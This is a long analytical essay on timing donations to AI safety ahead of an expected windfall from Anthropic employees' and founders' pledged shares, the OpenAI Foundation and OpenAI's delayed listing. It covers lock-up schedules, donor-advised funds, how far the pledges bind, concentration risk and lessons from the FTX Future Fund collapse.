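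Funders are short of staff too. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, writes that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money usually sits in an account for another year. Muehlhauser, a managing director there, was recruiting when he wrote this, and several readers doubted his claim. One, who sometimes recommends grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five groups that could each use another $10 million. Another estimated that the field had about 1,400 workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker, which sounds manageable. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that this ratio leaves out people who would join the field if funded, and that creating a new organisation takes far more time than renewing a grant.

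Muehlhauser's reply about the five groups matters more to small donors. He gave several reasons why a group that Coefficient Giving likes may still be short of money. It may want to depend less on one funder, it may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, or its request may be waiting for someone to read it. A small gift can pay for work that the large funder would approve of but hasn't yet funded. But Coefficient Giving may instead have looked at the extra work and decided it wasn't good enough, and an outsider often can't tell which.

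### What to fund in advance

New organisations are the clearest use for early money. Large new donors will have few staff at first and will mostly choose among groups that already exist, so whoever helps to start a group now can influence what the windfall later pays for. The sums can be small. In October 2023 Joel Becker, who makes grants from a budget Manifund gives him, granted Rob Long $7,200 so that he could spend five weeks researching AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million and tested an Anthropic model for signs that its welfare might matter. ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, was run part-time on $35,000 a year when it got $38,000 through Manifund. It now has five full-time staff.

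Early money also lets a project start building the track record that large funders want to see, which takes time. Its count of changed careers helped 80,000 Hours win its first large grant. Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* gives a newer example. An $8,000 grant started a review of AI safety research in 2024, a public post mentioned it, and Coefficient Giving then paid for the rest.

Training is a slower investment. MATS (2026) reports that 80% of its alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. Some of today's fellows will become the supervisors the field lacks, but few will before the lock-up ends next spring. Paying for training now therefore makes sense if the windfall lasts for years, but less so for someone who expects the decisive period to be over by 2028.

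Small donors can do little directly about the shortage of senior researchers. Coefficient Giving already encourages the groups it supports to ask for higher salaries, and a gift of $20,000 won't let a group outbid an AI company. The money may help more if it goes towards hiring a recruiter or an operations manager, who can take work off the group's senior staff.

Manifund proposes giving more people their own grantmaking budgets, which it calls regranting. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. Another $2 million would pay for a similar programme. With $5 million, Manifund could give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and try out 20 more with $50,000 each. It argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better spent than a professional's last $100,000, because they know of projects the professional has never heard of. It asks donors to add 5% for its own costs.

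Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, has long complained about the existing grant system. In a talk (Manifund, 2025), he said grants are slow, restrictive and based on what work costs rather than what it is worth. He also described "funder chicken", in which each funder holds back in the hope that another will pay. A reader suggested, and Chen liked, having a large funder repay whoever first backed a successful group. For example, a donor who gave $50,000 would get it back out of a later $500,000 grant and could use it to start something else. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already runs a version of this for selected grantmakers, but an ordinary donor can't count on repayment.

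Chen has also started Surplus, an incubator for software projects that help people reason and coordinate, explain AI to the public or support the field's own work. But in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, he advises young people who have just heard about the windfall to start projects rather than funds or other intermediaries. He argues that when money is plentiful, people and good ideas are scarce. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says in the same conversation that he has advised perhaps two dozen people not to start incubators, usually because they have never produced valuable work themselves in the field where they want to help others. He makes a tentative exception for Surplus.

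Coefficient Giving also launched Project Tailwind to find and fund people who want to start ambitious AI safety organisations. It had earlier advertised for recruiters to headhunt such founders, and *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* offered $5,000 for a successful referral. A funder that pays for introductions probably isn't short of cash for new groups. A small donor adds most before founders are ready to apply to such a funder, or while they wait for a decision.

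### Growing on money that hasn't arrived

A group that grows early puts the jobs of the people it hires at risk. In the example, a single gift of $200,000 raises the budget to $1.2 million, and the group must find another $200,000 every year to keep its new staff. If the windfall doesn't arrive or goes elsewhere, they lose their jobs, as some people did after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and grants it had promised went unpaid. The group may also end up weaker than if it had stayed small.

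A small gift may also change nothing about a group's growth, though on average its effect is in proportion to its size. A gift of $10,000 towards a $150,000 hire will complete the sum only about one time in fifteen, but when it does, it makes the whole hire possible. The average effect is much smaller if a large funder would have made up the difference anyway. That is less likely for very small projects, because Coefficient Giving's grants are getting bigger. Manifund's profiles of funders (2026) list 189 grants worth $324.3 million from Coefficient Giving's main AI fund in 2025 and 75 worth $240.6 million for part of 2026, a rise in the average grant from $1.7 million to $3.2 million.

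Finding those small projects takes knowledge that most donors lack. Manifund's successes are selected from its best grants, and most of the people who made those grants were insiders. Manifund says many of its best regrantors worked at AI labs. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that other funders may have turned down an unfunded proposal for good reasons. But it also describes two researchers who were leaving a major lab with job offers in hand. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker thinks they would probably never have started their organisation if the grant had come more slowly.

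The terms of a gift can reduce some of these risks. An unrestricted gift lets the group spend on whatever it needs most, which may be a manager one month and computing power the next. A gift that covers two years of a salary protects the new employee if the windfall is late, but it slows the group's growth. If the group in the example spreads the $200,000 over two years, it grows by only $100,000 now and gains room for $300,000 next year instead of $600,000. For a first hire, or for someone giving up a secure job, the slower growth is probably worth accepting.

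Before giving, a donor can ask who would supervise the new staff, whether a larger funder has already seen the plan, and what the group would cut if no more money came. A group with good answers is a better choice than one that only expects a lot of money later. A donor who can't judge the answers would do better to give through a regrantor or a fund, provided it will spend the money before the windfall.

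## When can the shares be turned into grants?

Most of the money that Anthropic's staff have pledged can't reach a working charity before spring 2027. Most of the founders' money won't arrive until late 2027 at the earliest, and OpenAI's staff are still waiting for their company to list. Smaller sums have already arrived from share sales before Anthropic's listing and from the OpenAI Foundation.

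### From pledge to payment

Suppose an engineer who joined Anthropic in 2022 has pledged one share to charity. With the three-for-one match, it should end up as four shares' worth of grants, or $332 at the listing price, but eight things have to happen first.

| Step | What happens | Likely timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vesting | The engineer earns full ownership of the share | Usually over about four years, so done by now |
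| Pledge | The engineer promises the share to charity | Done before the listing |
| Transfer | A DAF takes ownership | For most shares, spring 2027 |
| Match | Anthropic adds three of its own shares | When the engineer gives the share |
| End of lock-up | The DAF may sell | By 17 May 2027 |
| Sale | The DAF's provider sells all four shares | Days or weeks |
| Choice of charity | The engineer recommends a grant | No deadline |
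| Payment | The provider checks the charity and sends the money | Usually days or weeks |

A pledged share belongs to the engineer until the DAF receives it. By one account from March 2026, DAFs had received only about 1% of the stock that staff had set aside for them. Pollard reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, so most of the remaining transfers will have to wait. The wait also delays the engineer's tax deduction.

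Selling should be quick once the lock-up ends. Staff pledges and the match come to about 800 million shares, and investors traded 857 million Anthropic shares on the first day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Far fewer shares will trade on ordinary days, but DAF providers could spread their sales over some weeks.

How long donors will take to choose charities is much harder to predict. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, a DAF provider that Anthropic works with, told Pollard that he expects this younger generation to give faster than earlier donors did. Nash isn't a neutral judge, because Daffy benefits when people open accounts. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, also expects more urgency from people who think AI could be either very dangerous or very beneficial, though he says few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes.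 Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches funders with scientific projects, warned that charitable money is hard to spend well.

An engineer who chooses charities during the lock-up could recommend grants within days of the sale. One who starts looking in May might easily take until the end of the year, when many Americans donate for tax reasons.

Anthropic's $50 million gift to Bay Area nonprofits gives some idea of how quickly pledged money reaches charities. The company pledged it in November to a DAF at the San Francisco Foundation, for spending through 2027. Canelakes reports that the first $500,000, or 1%, went to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other local programmes. The gift was cash, so there was no lock-up to wait for, but most of it will still reach charities more than a month after the announcement.

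### What staff sold before the listing

Anthropic's tender offer of February 2026 gave staff their first large chance to give. Caproasia reports that the company first planned the sale at a valuation of $350 billion and then held it at $380 billion. By one account, staff sold about $5 billion of the $6 billion on offer, and each person could sell at most $10 million before tax. At those figures, at least 500 people took part. Someone who sold the maximum would have kept about $5 million after tax.

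Staff also told their DAFs to sell shares, but a cap set by either Anthropic or the DAF provider limited the sales to $250 million, less than staff wanted to sell. That would have been 1% to 2% of the February value of the staff pledges and the match, if both had been as large then as they were at the listing.

That amount is small compared with the windfall, but it is more than half of what donors other than Coefficient Giving are expected to give to AI safety this year. Much of the DAF money will go to other causes, and some may still be in the accounts. But work that Anthropic's staff already know and like could have received the first new money last spring.

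OpenAI's staff have also had chances to sell shares, even though the company isn't listed on a stock market. In October 2025, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a valuation of $500 billion. They can donate that cash whenever they like.

### Anthropic's lock-up

Two limits cover most of the locked shares. Canelakes reports that most holders must wait up to 180 days to sell, though the wait could end sooner, after Anthropic publishes its results for the first quarter of 2027. The founders must wait up to 365 days, or until after the third-quarter results if those come earlier, but they can sell some shares after around 180 days. Both periods run from the date of the final prospectus, 18 November 2026, so they end no later than 17 May and 18 November 2027, respectively.

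If the lock-ups ended early, after quarterly results, staff could sell a few weeks sooner at most, because companies usually publish first-quarter results between mid-April and mid-May. The founders, whose lock-up would end after third-quarter results, would probably also gain only a few weeks.

Within those limits, the prospectus releases shares in batches:

| Date | Shares released (up to) | Who can sell |
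| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million | Current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than founders |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million | Probably outside investors, for the most part |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | Probably outside investors, for the most part |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million | Probably outside investors, for the most part |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million | Probably outside investors, for the most part |
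| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion | Unclear |

The numbers come from MarketWatch, which reports that further releases follow roughly every two weeks after each set of results until all the shares are free. It doesn't identify who holds the shares in batches after the first. The batches from December to February contain both Class A and Class N shares, and Anthropic describes Class N holders as mainly strategic business partners. Most staff reportedly must wait until spring, which also suggests that outside investors hold most of the shares in these batches.

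If so, some existing funders of AI safety, such as Tallinn and the nonprofit that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's stake, may be able to sell before most of Anthropic's staff can. According to Pollard, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that the organization wanted to spend faster in response to the expected growth in funding. The money from the shares may therefore first reach AI safety groups as larger grants from their existing funders.

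The first batch let staff sell some shares before spring, when their lock-up is usually said to end. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), the limit was 10% of the group's locked shares and options. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, the 315 million shares in the batch were worth about $31 billion, roughly six times what staff sold in the February tender offer. Nobody outside the company knows how many they sold. If they sold a fifth, they raised about $6 billion before tax, more than in February.

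People who sold shares could give the cash to charity this month, and those with a large tax bill for 2026 have a reason to do so before the year ends. But Anthropic matches gifts of equity, so an early employee who hasn't used up the three-for-one match would get far more money to charity by donating shares next spring than by selling them now and donating the cash.

These releases may also lower the price charities get, because DAFs will be selling while many more shares are coming onto the market. MarketWatch calculates that the shares available for trading will rise from 1.127 billion to about 2.75 billion by 2 February, before the much larger release that follows the annual results. The schedule is public, though, so investors may already have allowed for much of the increase.

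### How good the forecasts were

Anthropic listed sooner than forecasters expected when the debate began. The prediction market that Kaufman used in December 2025 had a median listing date of June 2027. By March 2026, another market, Kalshi, put the chance of a listing that year at 67%, and Caproasia cites reports that Anthropic planned to list in October and raise $60 billion. Anthropic (2026) announced its draft filing on 1 June, before it had set a price or a number of shares, and said the offering depended on market conditions. It listed 171 days after that announcement.

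A donor who added a six-month lock-up to the December 2025 median would have expected staff money around the end of 2027. The money is now due in May 2027, seven months sooner. This cut charities' preparation time from about two years to seventeen months, which matters most for groups that can expand only by training new supervisors.

Forecasts of the giving itself are rougher. One from March 2026 was that Anthropic's staff would begin giving to causes concerned with the long-run future, including AI safety, on at least Coefficient Giving's scale three to nine months after a listing. Counted from 19 November, that period runs from 19 February to 19 August 2027. The later half looks more likely, because the full lock-up ends almost exactly six months after the listing and donors will then need time to choose what to fund.

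Staff could start giving as early as winter. They could already have money from the February tender offer and the first day of trading, and the release after the annual results may include some of their shares. But most of what they have pledged would still be locked up, so the largest gifts could come in summer or later.

### The founders and the Public Benefit Fund

The founders can begin selling some of their shares around May, but they have more to decide than their staff do. Giving away billions of dollars each through private foundations would mean hiring people and setting up a way to choose grants. They can also give cash before the lock-up ends. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children. Pollard, who reported this, gives no amount, and the gift is unrelated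 to AI safety. Large founder grants to AI safety before the end of 2027 are possible, but nothing announced so far suggests they will happen.

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund has no published timetable for paying out its money. Anthropic has promised more information about the fund's governance in the coming months. The company needn't wait for thousands of employees to make their own choices, but it hasn't committed to spending a set amount in any year.

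### OpenAI's listing and its foundation

OpenAI has repeatedly put off its listing. In June, the company was considering a delay while its chief executive, Sam Altman, held out for a $1 trillion valuation, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. Altman then told Fortune that the company wouldn't rush, according to *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026). By November, its president, Greg Brockman, was saying only that OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026).

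The latest report, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), says that OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027, but gives no source for the date. OpenAI is also trying to raise up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it attracted less interest than it had hoped. Weak demand from private investors could easily delay the listing again.

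OpenAI hasn't announced lock-up terms. If it lists between January and June 2027 with a 180-day lock-up, most staff could start selling between July and December, and large grants would probably follow in 2028. Another organised sale before the listing could make some of that money available sooner.

The OpenAI Foundation is already making grants, though slowly for its size. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts its 2025 grants at about $41 million. It held $140.2 billion of OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion of rights to more shares at year-end, so it gave away about 2.5 cents for every $100 it owned.

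Grantmaking has sped up since. *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news brief published by TMTPost on 4 December, reports that the foundation approved $1 billion of grants over the previous eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars of it. That appears to meet its promise to give at least $1 billion in a year, if grants approved but not yet paid count. The $1 billion is only 0.6% of the foundation's holdings at the end of 2025.

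Some of this money goes to causes unrelated to AI safety. In October, OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits that provide local services, arts and journalism. But the foundation's grants show that an owner of private shares can give large amounts before the company goes public, so its future spending depends more on its own decisions than on OpenAI's plans to list.

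### Attempts to bring the money forward

Anthropic employees who wanted to give before the listing had few ways to do it. Their contracts generally barred selling shares outside a tender offer or borrowing against them. Early investors faced similar restrictions. Anthropic could have allowed more sales but was reluctant to.

Manifund (2025) proposed an equity swap to get around the problem. In its example, an employee puts $25,000 of stock into an account run by Manifund, and Anthropic's match brings the total to $100,000. The employee then swaps the shares for $100,000 of charitable cash from an outside donor.

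Ordinary donors couldn't buy Anthropic shares at the time, and holding some through the swap would have given Dave more to donate if the company did well. For Alice, the swap also guarded against changes in her own values. Manifund argued that in 2025 she needn't leave every decision until 2028, when she might care about different things.

The plan needed Anthropic's agreement, but Manifund noted in April 2025 that the company wasn't very interested and was working on a different arrangement with DAFs. The swap would have turned out to be expensive for Alice's causes. Manifund's example valued Anthropic at $60 billion, and the listing valued it at about 25 times that. Even after allowing for shares issued since, Dave's side would now be worth well over $1 million, instead of the $500,000 in the example. By this measure, the trade would have been worthwhile for Alice only if a dollar in 2025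 did more than ten times as much good as a dollar will do once Dave can sell.

The swap might still have been a reasonable bet. Alice couldn't know that the shares would rise so much, and she would have got $100,000 to a charity two years before she could otherwise have given most of her stock. But giving early can cost a donor whose money is in a fast-growing company far more than it costs a small donor with savings in an ordinary index fund.

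Informal donation trades don't require transferring any shares. A donor gives cash now to charities that an Anthropic employee chooses, and the employee later gives some of their own money to charities that the donor chooses. No court would enforce the employee's promise. The employee may leave before the shares vest, change their mind about which charities are best, or remember the terms differently. The two people also have to agree on how much the employee will give later. If the employee expects the shares to triple, a dollar today might be worth one later dollar or three. One donation adviser who described such trades thought they were very difficult to get right, even between people who broadly share the same aims.

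The trade brings money forward only if the employee directs the donor's cash to work it wouldn't otherwise have funded, or if the donor gives more because of the promise. If the donor would have given $50,000 to the employee's chosen charity anyway, the charity gains nothing from the deal, and the donor gains control of $50,000 of the employee's later giving.

Donors and Anthropic's staff have much less reason to swap now that the company is listed. Anyone can buy the shares, so donors like Dave no longer need an employee's help, and most employees have less than six months to wait. A swap or trade could still help a founder, who must hold most shares until late 2027, or an OpenAI employee, who has no listing date. Otherwise, it is simpler for the employee to wait and the small donor to give directly.

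### How long a gift still counts as early

The value of an early gift depends on when the charity spends it, or on when the money lets it make a commitment such as hiring someone. Suppose a donor gives $100,000 on 1 January 2027, the charity spends it evenly over the year, and staff money arrives on 1 July and doubles funding for the charity's work. If η = 1, a dollar spent after that date does half as much good as one spent before it.

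Half of the gift pays for work before July and half for work after it. On average, each dollar does 1.5 times as much good as a dollar held until July. If the charity spends everything before July, the ratio is 2. If the donor waits until 1 April and the charity again takes twelve months to spend the money, only a quarter is spent before July, and the ratio falls to 1.25.

These figures assume that the charity spends the gift separately from its other income. A charity that expects more money in summer could spend the whole gift now and cover its later costs with that money. For a charity with ample reserves, the ratio could be close to 1 even for a gift made today.

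The short wait also means a donor earns less by holding on to the money. At a 7% annual return, money grows by only 3.4% in six months. With η = 1, giving now is better than waiting two years if there is at least a 25% chance that funding will double. For a six-month wait, a chance of about 7% is enough, provided the charity can spend the gift before the new money arrives.

The cut-off differs for each pool. These dates assume that donors need at least a month or two to choose charities after they can sell, and they could easily turn out to be too early:

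| Source of money | When the shares can become cash | When the charity should spend an early gift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic staff and the match | A small part since 2026; the rest by 17 May 2027 | Before about July 2027 |
| Anthropic's founders | Some from about May 2027; the rest by 18 November 2027 | Before the end of 2027, or possibly much later |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | No payout timetable | No clear cut-off |
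| OpenAI staff | Between July and December 2027, if the company lists by June with a 180-day lock-up | Before early 2028 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Already making grants | As soon as possible for work it may fund |

A donor deciding in December 2026 has about seven months before staff money is likely to arrive in large amounts. A group ready to hire in January can make good use of a gift in that time. A gift towards a two-year training programme will mostly pay for work done after July, although the programme may still benefit from starting sooner.

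The July cut-off doesn't apply to work that Anthropic's staff are unlikely to fund. If only the founders would fund it, a gift in autumn 2027 could still come before their money arrives. If none of these donors would fund it, the timing of the share money is no reason to hurry.

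## Could the money fail to arrive?

These cut-off dates depend on the money arriving. But its owners could change their minds, their shares could lose most of their value, or donors could leave the money in charitable accounts for years. Preventing one of these problems may not prevent the others. For example, an employee who has put shares into a donor-advised fund (DAF) can't take them back, but the shares can still fall in price and charities may still wait years for a grant.

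### How far the pledges bind

Canelakes reports that Anthropic's prospectus calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. A founder can reduce, postpone or drop the gift without breaking a contract. American courts sometimes enforce a written promise to a charity that has relied on it, but the founders haven't named any charities, so nobody has an obvious right to sue.

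The founders' reputations probably bind them more than the law does. Dario Amodei set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay about the danger of extreme wealth concentration, and Sataua notes that Anthropic repeated it in its prospectus. Breaking a pledge this public would be embarrassing. But the founders have set no date, so any of them could put off giving for decades without openly breaking the pledge.

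An employee's gift is final under US law once a DAF provider owns the shares, although providers nearly always follow the employee's advice on where the money goes. Some people who follow the company have called the staff pledges legally binding because they believed the shares were already in DAFs, but in March only about 1% of the pledged stock was. Most of the rest still belongs to the employees, so a cautious donor would assume that some of them could keep it.

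An employee who backed out would cost charity much more than they gained. If they kept a share worth $83 before tax, charity would lose $332 under the three-for-one match, or $166 under the newer one-for-one match.

Anthropic's side of the match looks firmer. Rijo lists a donation-matching agreement among the material contracts filed with the prospectus, and the company has already recorded an expense for matching shares. But the company doesn't have to match shares that employees never give.

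| Pool | Who could still stop or delay the gift |
| --- | --- |
| Founders' pledge | Each founder, at any time |
| Staff shares not yet transferred | Probably the employee, who still owns them |
| Shares already in a DAF | Nobody can reclaim them, but the donor can delay grants |
| Company match | Mainly the employee, by not giving the share to be matched |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic, which owns the fund and decides when it pays |

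### Two weeks of share prices

On the first day of trading, TechCrunch valued the staff pledges, the match and the Public Benefit Fund at about $156 billion, using a share price of about $95. Two sessions later, Canelakes repeated the calculation at $87.64 and got $144 billion. The price moved by more than $30 within those three sessions.

The share price has swung further since. The shares fell to $73.85 in the last week of November, below the listing price, then closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports that they touched a record $123.18 on 3 December, and also gives a price of $119.68 for that day.

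| When | Share price | Staff pledges, match and fund | Including the founders' pledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November, early trading | about $95 | $156 billion | $285 billion |
| 23 November, close | $87.64 | $144 billion | $263 billion |
| Low in the week of 23 November | $73.85 | $122 billion | $221 billion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $175 billion | $319 billion |
| 3 December, during trading | $119.68 | $197 billion | $359 billion |

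The four pools gained about $137 billion between the November low and 3 December, more than 80 times what AI safety is expected to receive this year. Charities can't use any of that gain yet, and it could disappear just as quickly.

Even if the shares fell to $8.30, a tenth of the listing price, the staff pledges and the match would still be worth about $6.6 billion. But if donors spent 5% of that a year, they would give $330 million across all their causes, which would change little for AI safety. A crash that deep would probably also make some employees less willing to give, since many hold most of their wealth in the same shares.

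### Too much in one stock

The most likely new donors to AI safety hold Anthropic shares, and so do some of the field's current funders. If the shares collapse, the field could lose the new money it expects just as those funders become poorer.

Big companies are usually safer than small ones, but any single stock is risky. The finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder studied about 26,000 American stocks going back to 1926 and found that most had returned less over their lifetimes than one-month Treasury bills. About 4% of the companies accounted for all of the market's net gain. Anthropic may be among that 4%, but its price doesn't always move with the market. On 23 November, Anthropic fell by 1.4% while the Nasdaq rose by roughly 6%.

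Donors can reduce this risk by selling some shares and putting the proceeds in cash or unrelated investments. Suppose AI safety's entire future funding is $10 billion of Anthropic stock, which has an even chance of tripling or losing four-fifths of its value. With η = 1, the last column shows the certain sum that would do as much good as each plan:

| Amount sold now | If the shares triple | If they fall by four-fifths | Average | Equivalent certain sum |
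| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $30 billion | $2 billion | $16 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Half | $20 billion | $6 billion | $13 billion | $11.0 billion |
| All | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |

Keeping all the shares yields the most money on average but does the least good, because much of the extra money arrives when the field already has plenty. Selling half does the most good of the three plans. If nobody else has sold, the first dollar moved into cash does about 2.7 times as much good as a dollar left in the shares.

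The example assumes that AI safety has no other source of money, which exaggerates the gain from selling. Selling would also lower the share price. One rough estimate is that selling 10% of the company evenly over six months would lower it by 8%. The staff pledges and the match come to about 4% of the company, so by that estimate selling them would lower the price by only a few per cent. Large sales by the founders might lower it further if investors took them as a sign that the founders had lost confidence.

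Staff who didn't sell their shares in this year's tender offer have gained by waiting so far. The company listed at about four times the valuation used in that offer, and the share price has risen further since. This may make them reluctant to sell next spring, even if selling would be better for the causes they care about.

### How other wealthy donors have followed through

The nearest precedent for the Anthropic founders' promise is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010. Its signatories promise to give away at least half their wealth during their lifetimes or in their wills. Neither promise is legally binding.

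In 2025, the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning American think tank, compared estimates of signatories' wealth with public records of their giving. It found that of 22 signatories who had died, only eight (36%) had given away half their wealth, either before they died or through their estates. Among the living original American signatories, it found that only Laura and John Arnold had done so.

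Many of the others had gained wealth faster than they gave it away. The think tank found that the combined wealth of 32 original signatories who were still billionaires had risen by 283% since 2010, or 166% after inflation. That is about 9% a year before inflation. A donor whose fortune grows that fast can give away 5% of it every year and still get richer.

The original American signatories had still given an estimated $206 billion. About 80% of that went to private foundations, many of which spend slowly. The organisation that runs the pledge called the study misleading and said its data were incomplete. Public records do miss anonymous gifts, but it would take a great many to change the overall finding.

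These results don't give a probability that Anthropic's founders will keep their promise. Most signatories of the Giving Pledge are still alive and have time to fulfil it. The founders could also fall far short and still give a great deal. If they gave a tenth of what they have pledged by 2030, it would be about $11 billion at the listing price.

Donors generally spend DAF money faster than foundations spend theirs. American DAFs pay out roughly a quarter of their assets each year, according to the National Philanthropic Trust, itself a DAF provider. But that average includes people who put money in and give it away within months, so it can be high even when many accounts make no grants. A Council of Michigan Foundations study of more than 2,600 accounts found that 35% made no grants in 2020 and 57% paid out less than 5%.

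Suppose Anthropic's staff pledges and the match were valued at the listing price, and donors gave away a quarter of what remained each year. Charities would receive about $16.5 billion in the first year. Ignoring investment growth, donors would give away half the money in about two and a half years. At 5% a year, that would take more than 13 years.

### Will Anthropic's donors be faster?

Some of Anthropic's founders cared about charity long before they had a fortune or a company image to protect. According to Pollard, Kaplan has recalled a car journey with Dario Amodei, when both were doctoral students, during which they discussed which causes could do the most good. By 2010, Dario was donating to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective ones. Daniela Amodei has served on GiveWell's board.

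Staff who used the full match committed up to half their grants before they knew what the shares would be worth, so they don't have to decide again whether to give. Many also think very powerful AI could arrive within a few years, so money left in an account until 2035 might come too late to affect the outcome.

But expecting powerful AI can also be a reason to wait. An employee who expects Anthropic's shares to rise tenfold may want to hold them, and one who thinks the most dangerous period will begin in 2029 may want to save money for it. The founders also have a company to run and may put off giving until competition with other AI companies eases.

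Sudden wealth can delay giving. Fortune (2026) describes newly rich AI workers who get advice from lawyers, financial advisers and colleagues at once, then go back to work without deciding. Others give to the first credible organisation that makes a good pitch. A donor-advised fund (DAF) also removes the tax deadline that might otherwise push donors to choose a charity.

People's priorities also change. One Anthropic employee who had pledged half their equity to charities later thought this might have been a mistake, because political giving might do more good. Other employees may lose interest in AI safety, or decide that Anthropic already does enough work on it.

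Well-informed observers disagree about how much the founders will give. One sceptic offered an even bet that Dario Amodei would give less than $1 billion before June 2027. Another person in the same discussion expected the founders to give substantially more over four or five years. They could both be right, because the founders can't sell many shares before May, so a small total by June would be weak evidence of their long-term plans.

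### FTX's Future Fund

Effective altruists have counted on a windfall before. Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded the crypto exchange FTX in 2019 and said he wanted to make money to give away. In mid-2021 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to causes favoured by effective altruists. By spring 2022, Bankman-Fried was worth an estimated $24 billion, and he intended to give away nearly all of it.

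Many effective altruists therefore argued that the movement now lacked people and good projects more than money, so a talented person should usually start or join a project instead of earning money to donate. They encouraged organisations to plan projects that could use large sums, and to spend more freely when it saved time. Some treated the fortunes as money already raised. By one calculation, about $200 million spent on building the movement had raised more than $30 billion, a return of 150 to 1, although most of that money was still in FTX.

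Some people who gave this advice also warned that funding could fall sharply if FTX crashed. They still thought organisations should prepare especially for a large increase, because good plans would make more difference if the money came. That makes sense for an organisation deciding whether to develop ambitious plans, but a small donor has more reason to focus on the possibility that the money never comes, because that is when a dollar held back does the most good.

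FTX did this giving mainly through the Future Fund, which launched in February 2022 with AI safety among its priorities. It aimed to give between $100 million and $1 billion that year. It ran an open call for projects, rejecting more than 95% of applicants, and gave selected people their own budgets to make grants. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million in grants and investments, and by September about $160 million, not all of which it had paid.

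In early November 2022, a news report about the finances of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, set off a rush of withdrawals from FTX. The exchange couldn't pay its customers, because about $8 billion of their money was missing and Alameda had used much of it. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

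Groups still waiting for payment lost money they had planned around. Those that had already received grants might have to return the money, because the people running a bankrupt company can try to recover some of the payments it made before it failed, which is called a clawback. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, decided to return its $1.25 million grant. Many smaller groups didn't know for months whether they could safely spend their grants.

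Other funders couldn't easily fill the gap left by the field's newest large funder. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in the programmes that covered AI safety, then raised its standard for grants. Moskovitz and Tuna, the field's biggest existing donors, had also become much poorer, because much of their wealth came from Meta, whose shares fell by about 64% during 2022. A donor who still had cash that winter could keep a good project going when few others would pay for it.

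FTX had also put $500 million into Anthropic in 2022. The bankruptcy estate sold those shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, before most of Anthropic's rise in value.

### What carries over to Anthropic

Anthropic's finances are far stronger than FTX's were. It sells a product that businesses use and had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand before the listing. It also had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

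Anthropic's shares could still fall a long way. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and its commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion, which is about twelve years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic needs to keep growing fast to meet those commitments comfortably, and investors could lose confidence long before it ran short of cash.

Clawbacks are a much smaller danger. Employees earned their shares through work, so the shares they donate are their own property. If Anthropic went bankrupt years later, its creditors would ordinarily have no claim on those donations. Gifts from Anthropic itself would carry slightly more risk, but only if it was already in serious financial trouble when it made them.

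The most direct parallel is the danger that charities will plan around money they don't have. A group that hires in January because it expects money from Anthropic donors in July takes the same kind of risk as one that hired on an unpaid Future Fund grant. It may have even less to go on, because the Future Fund had at least approved a specific grant. The group can protect itself by counting only signed grants as income and keeping enough cash to wind down a project properly.

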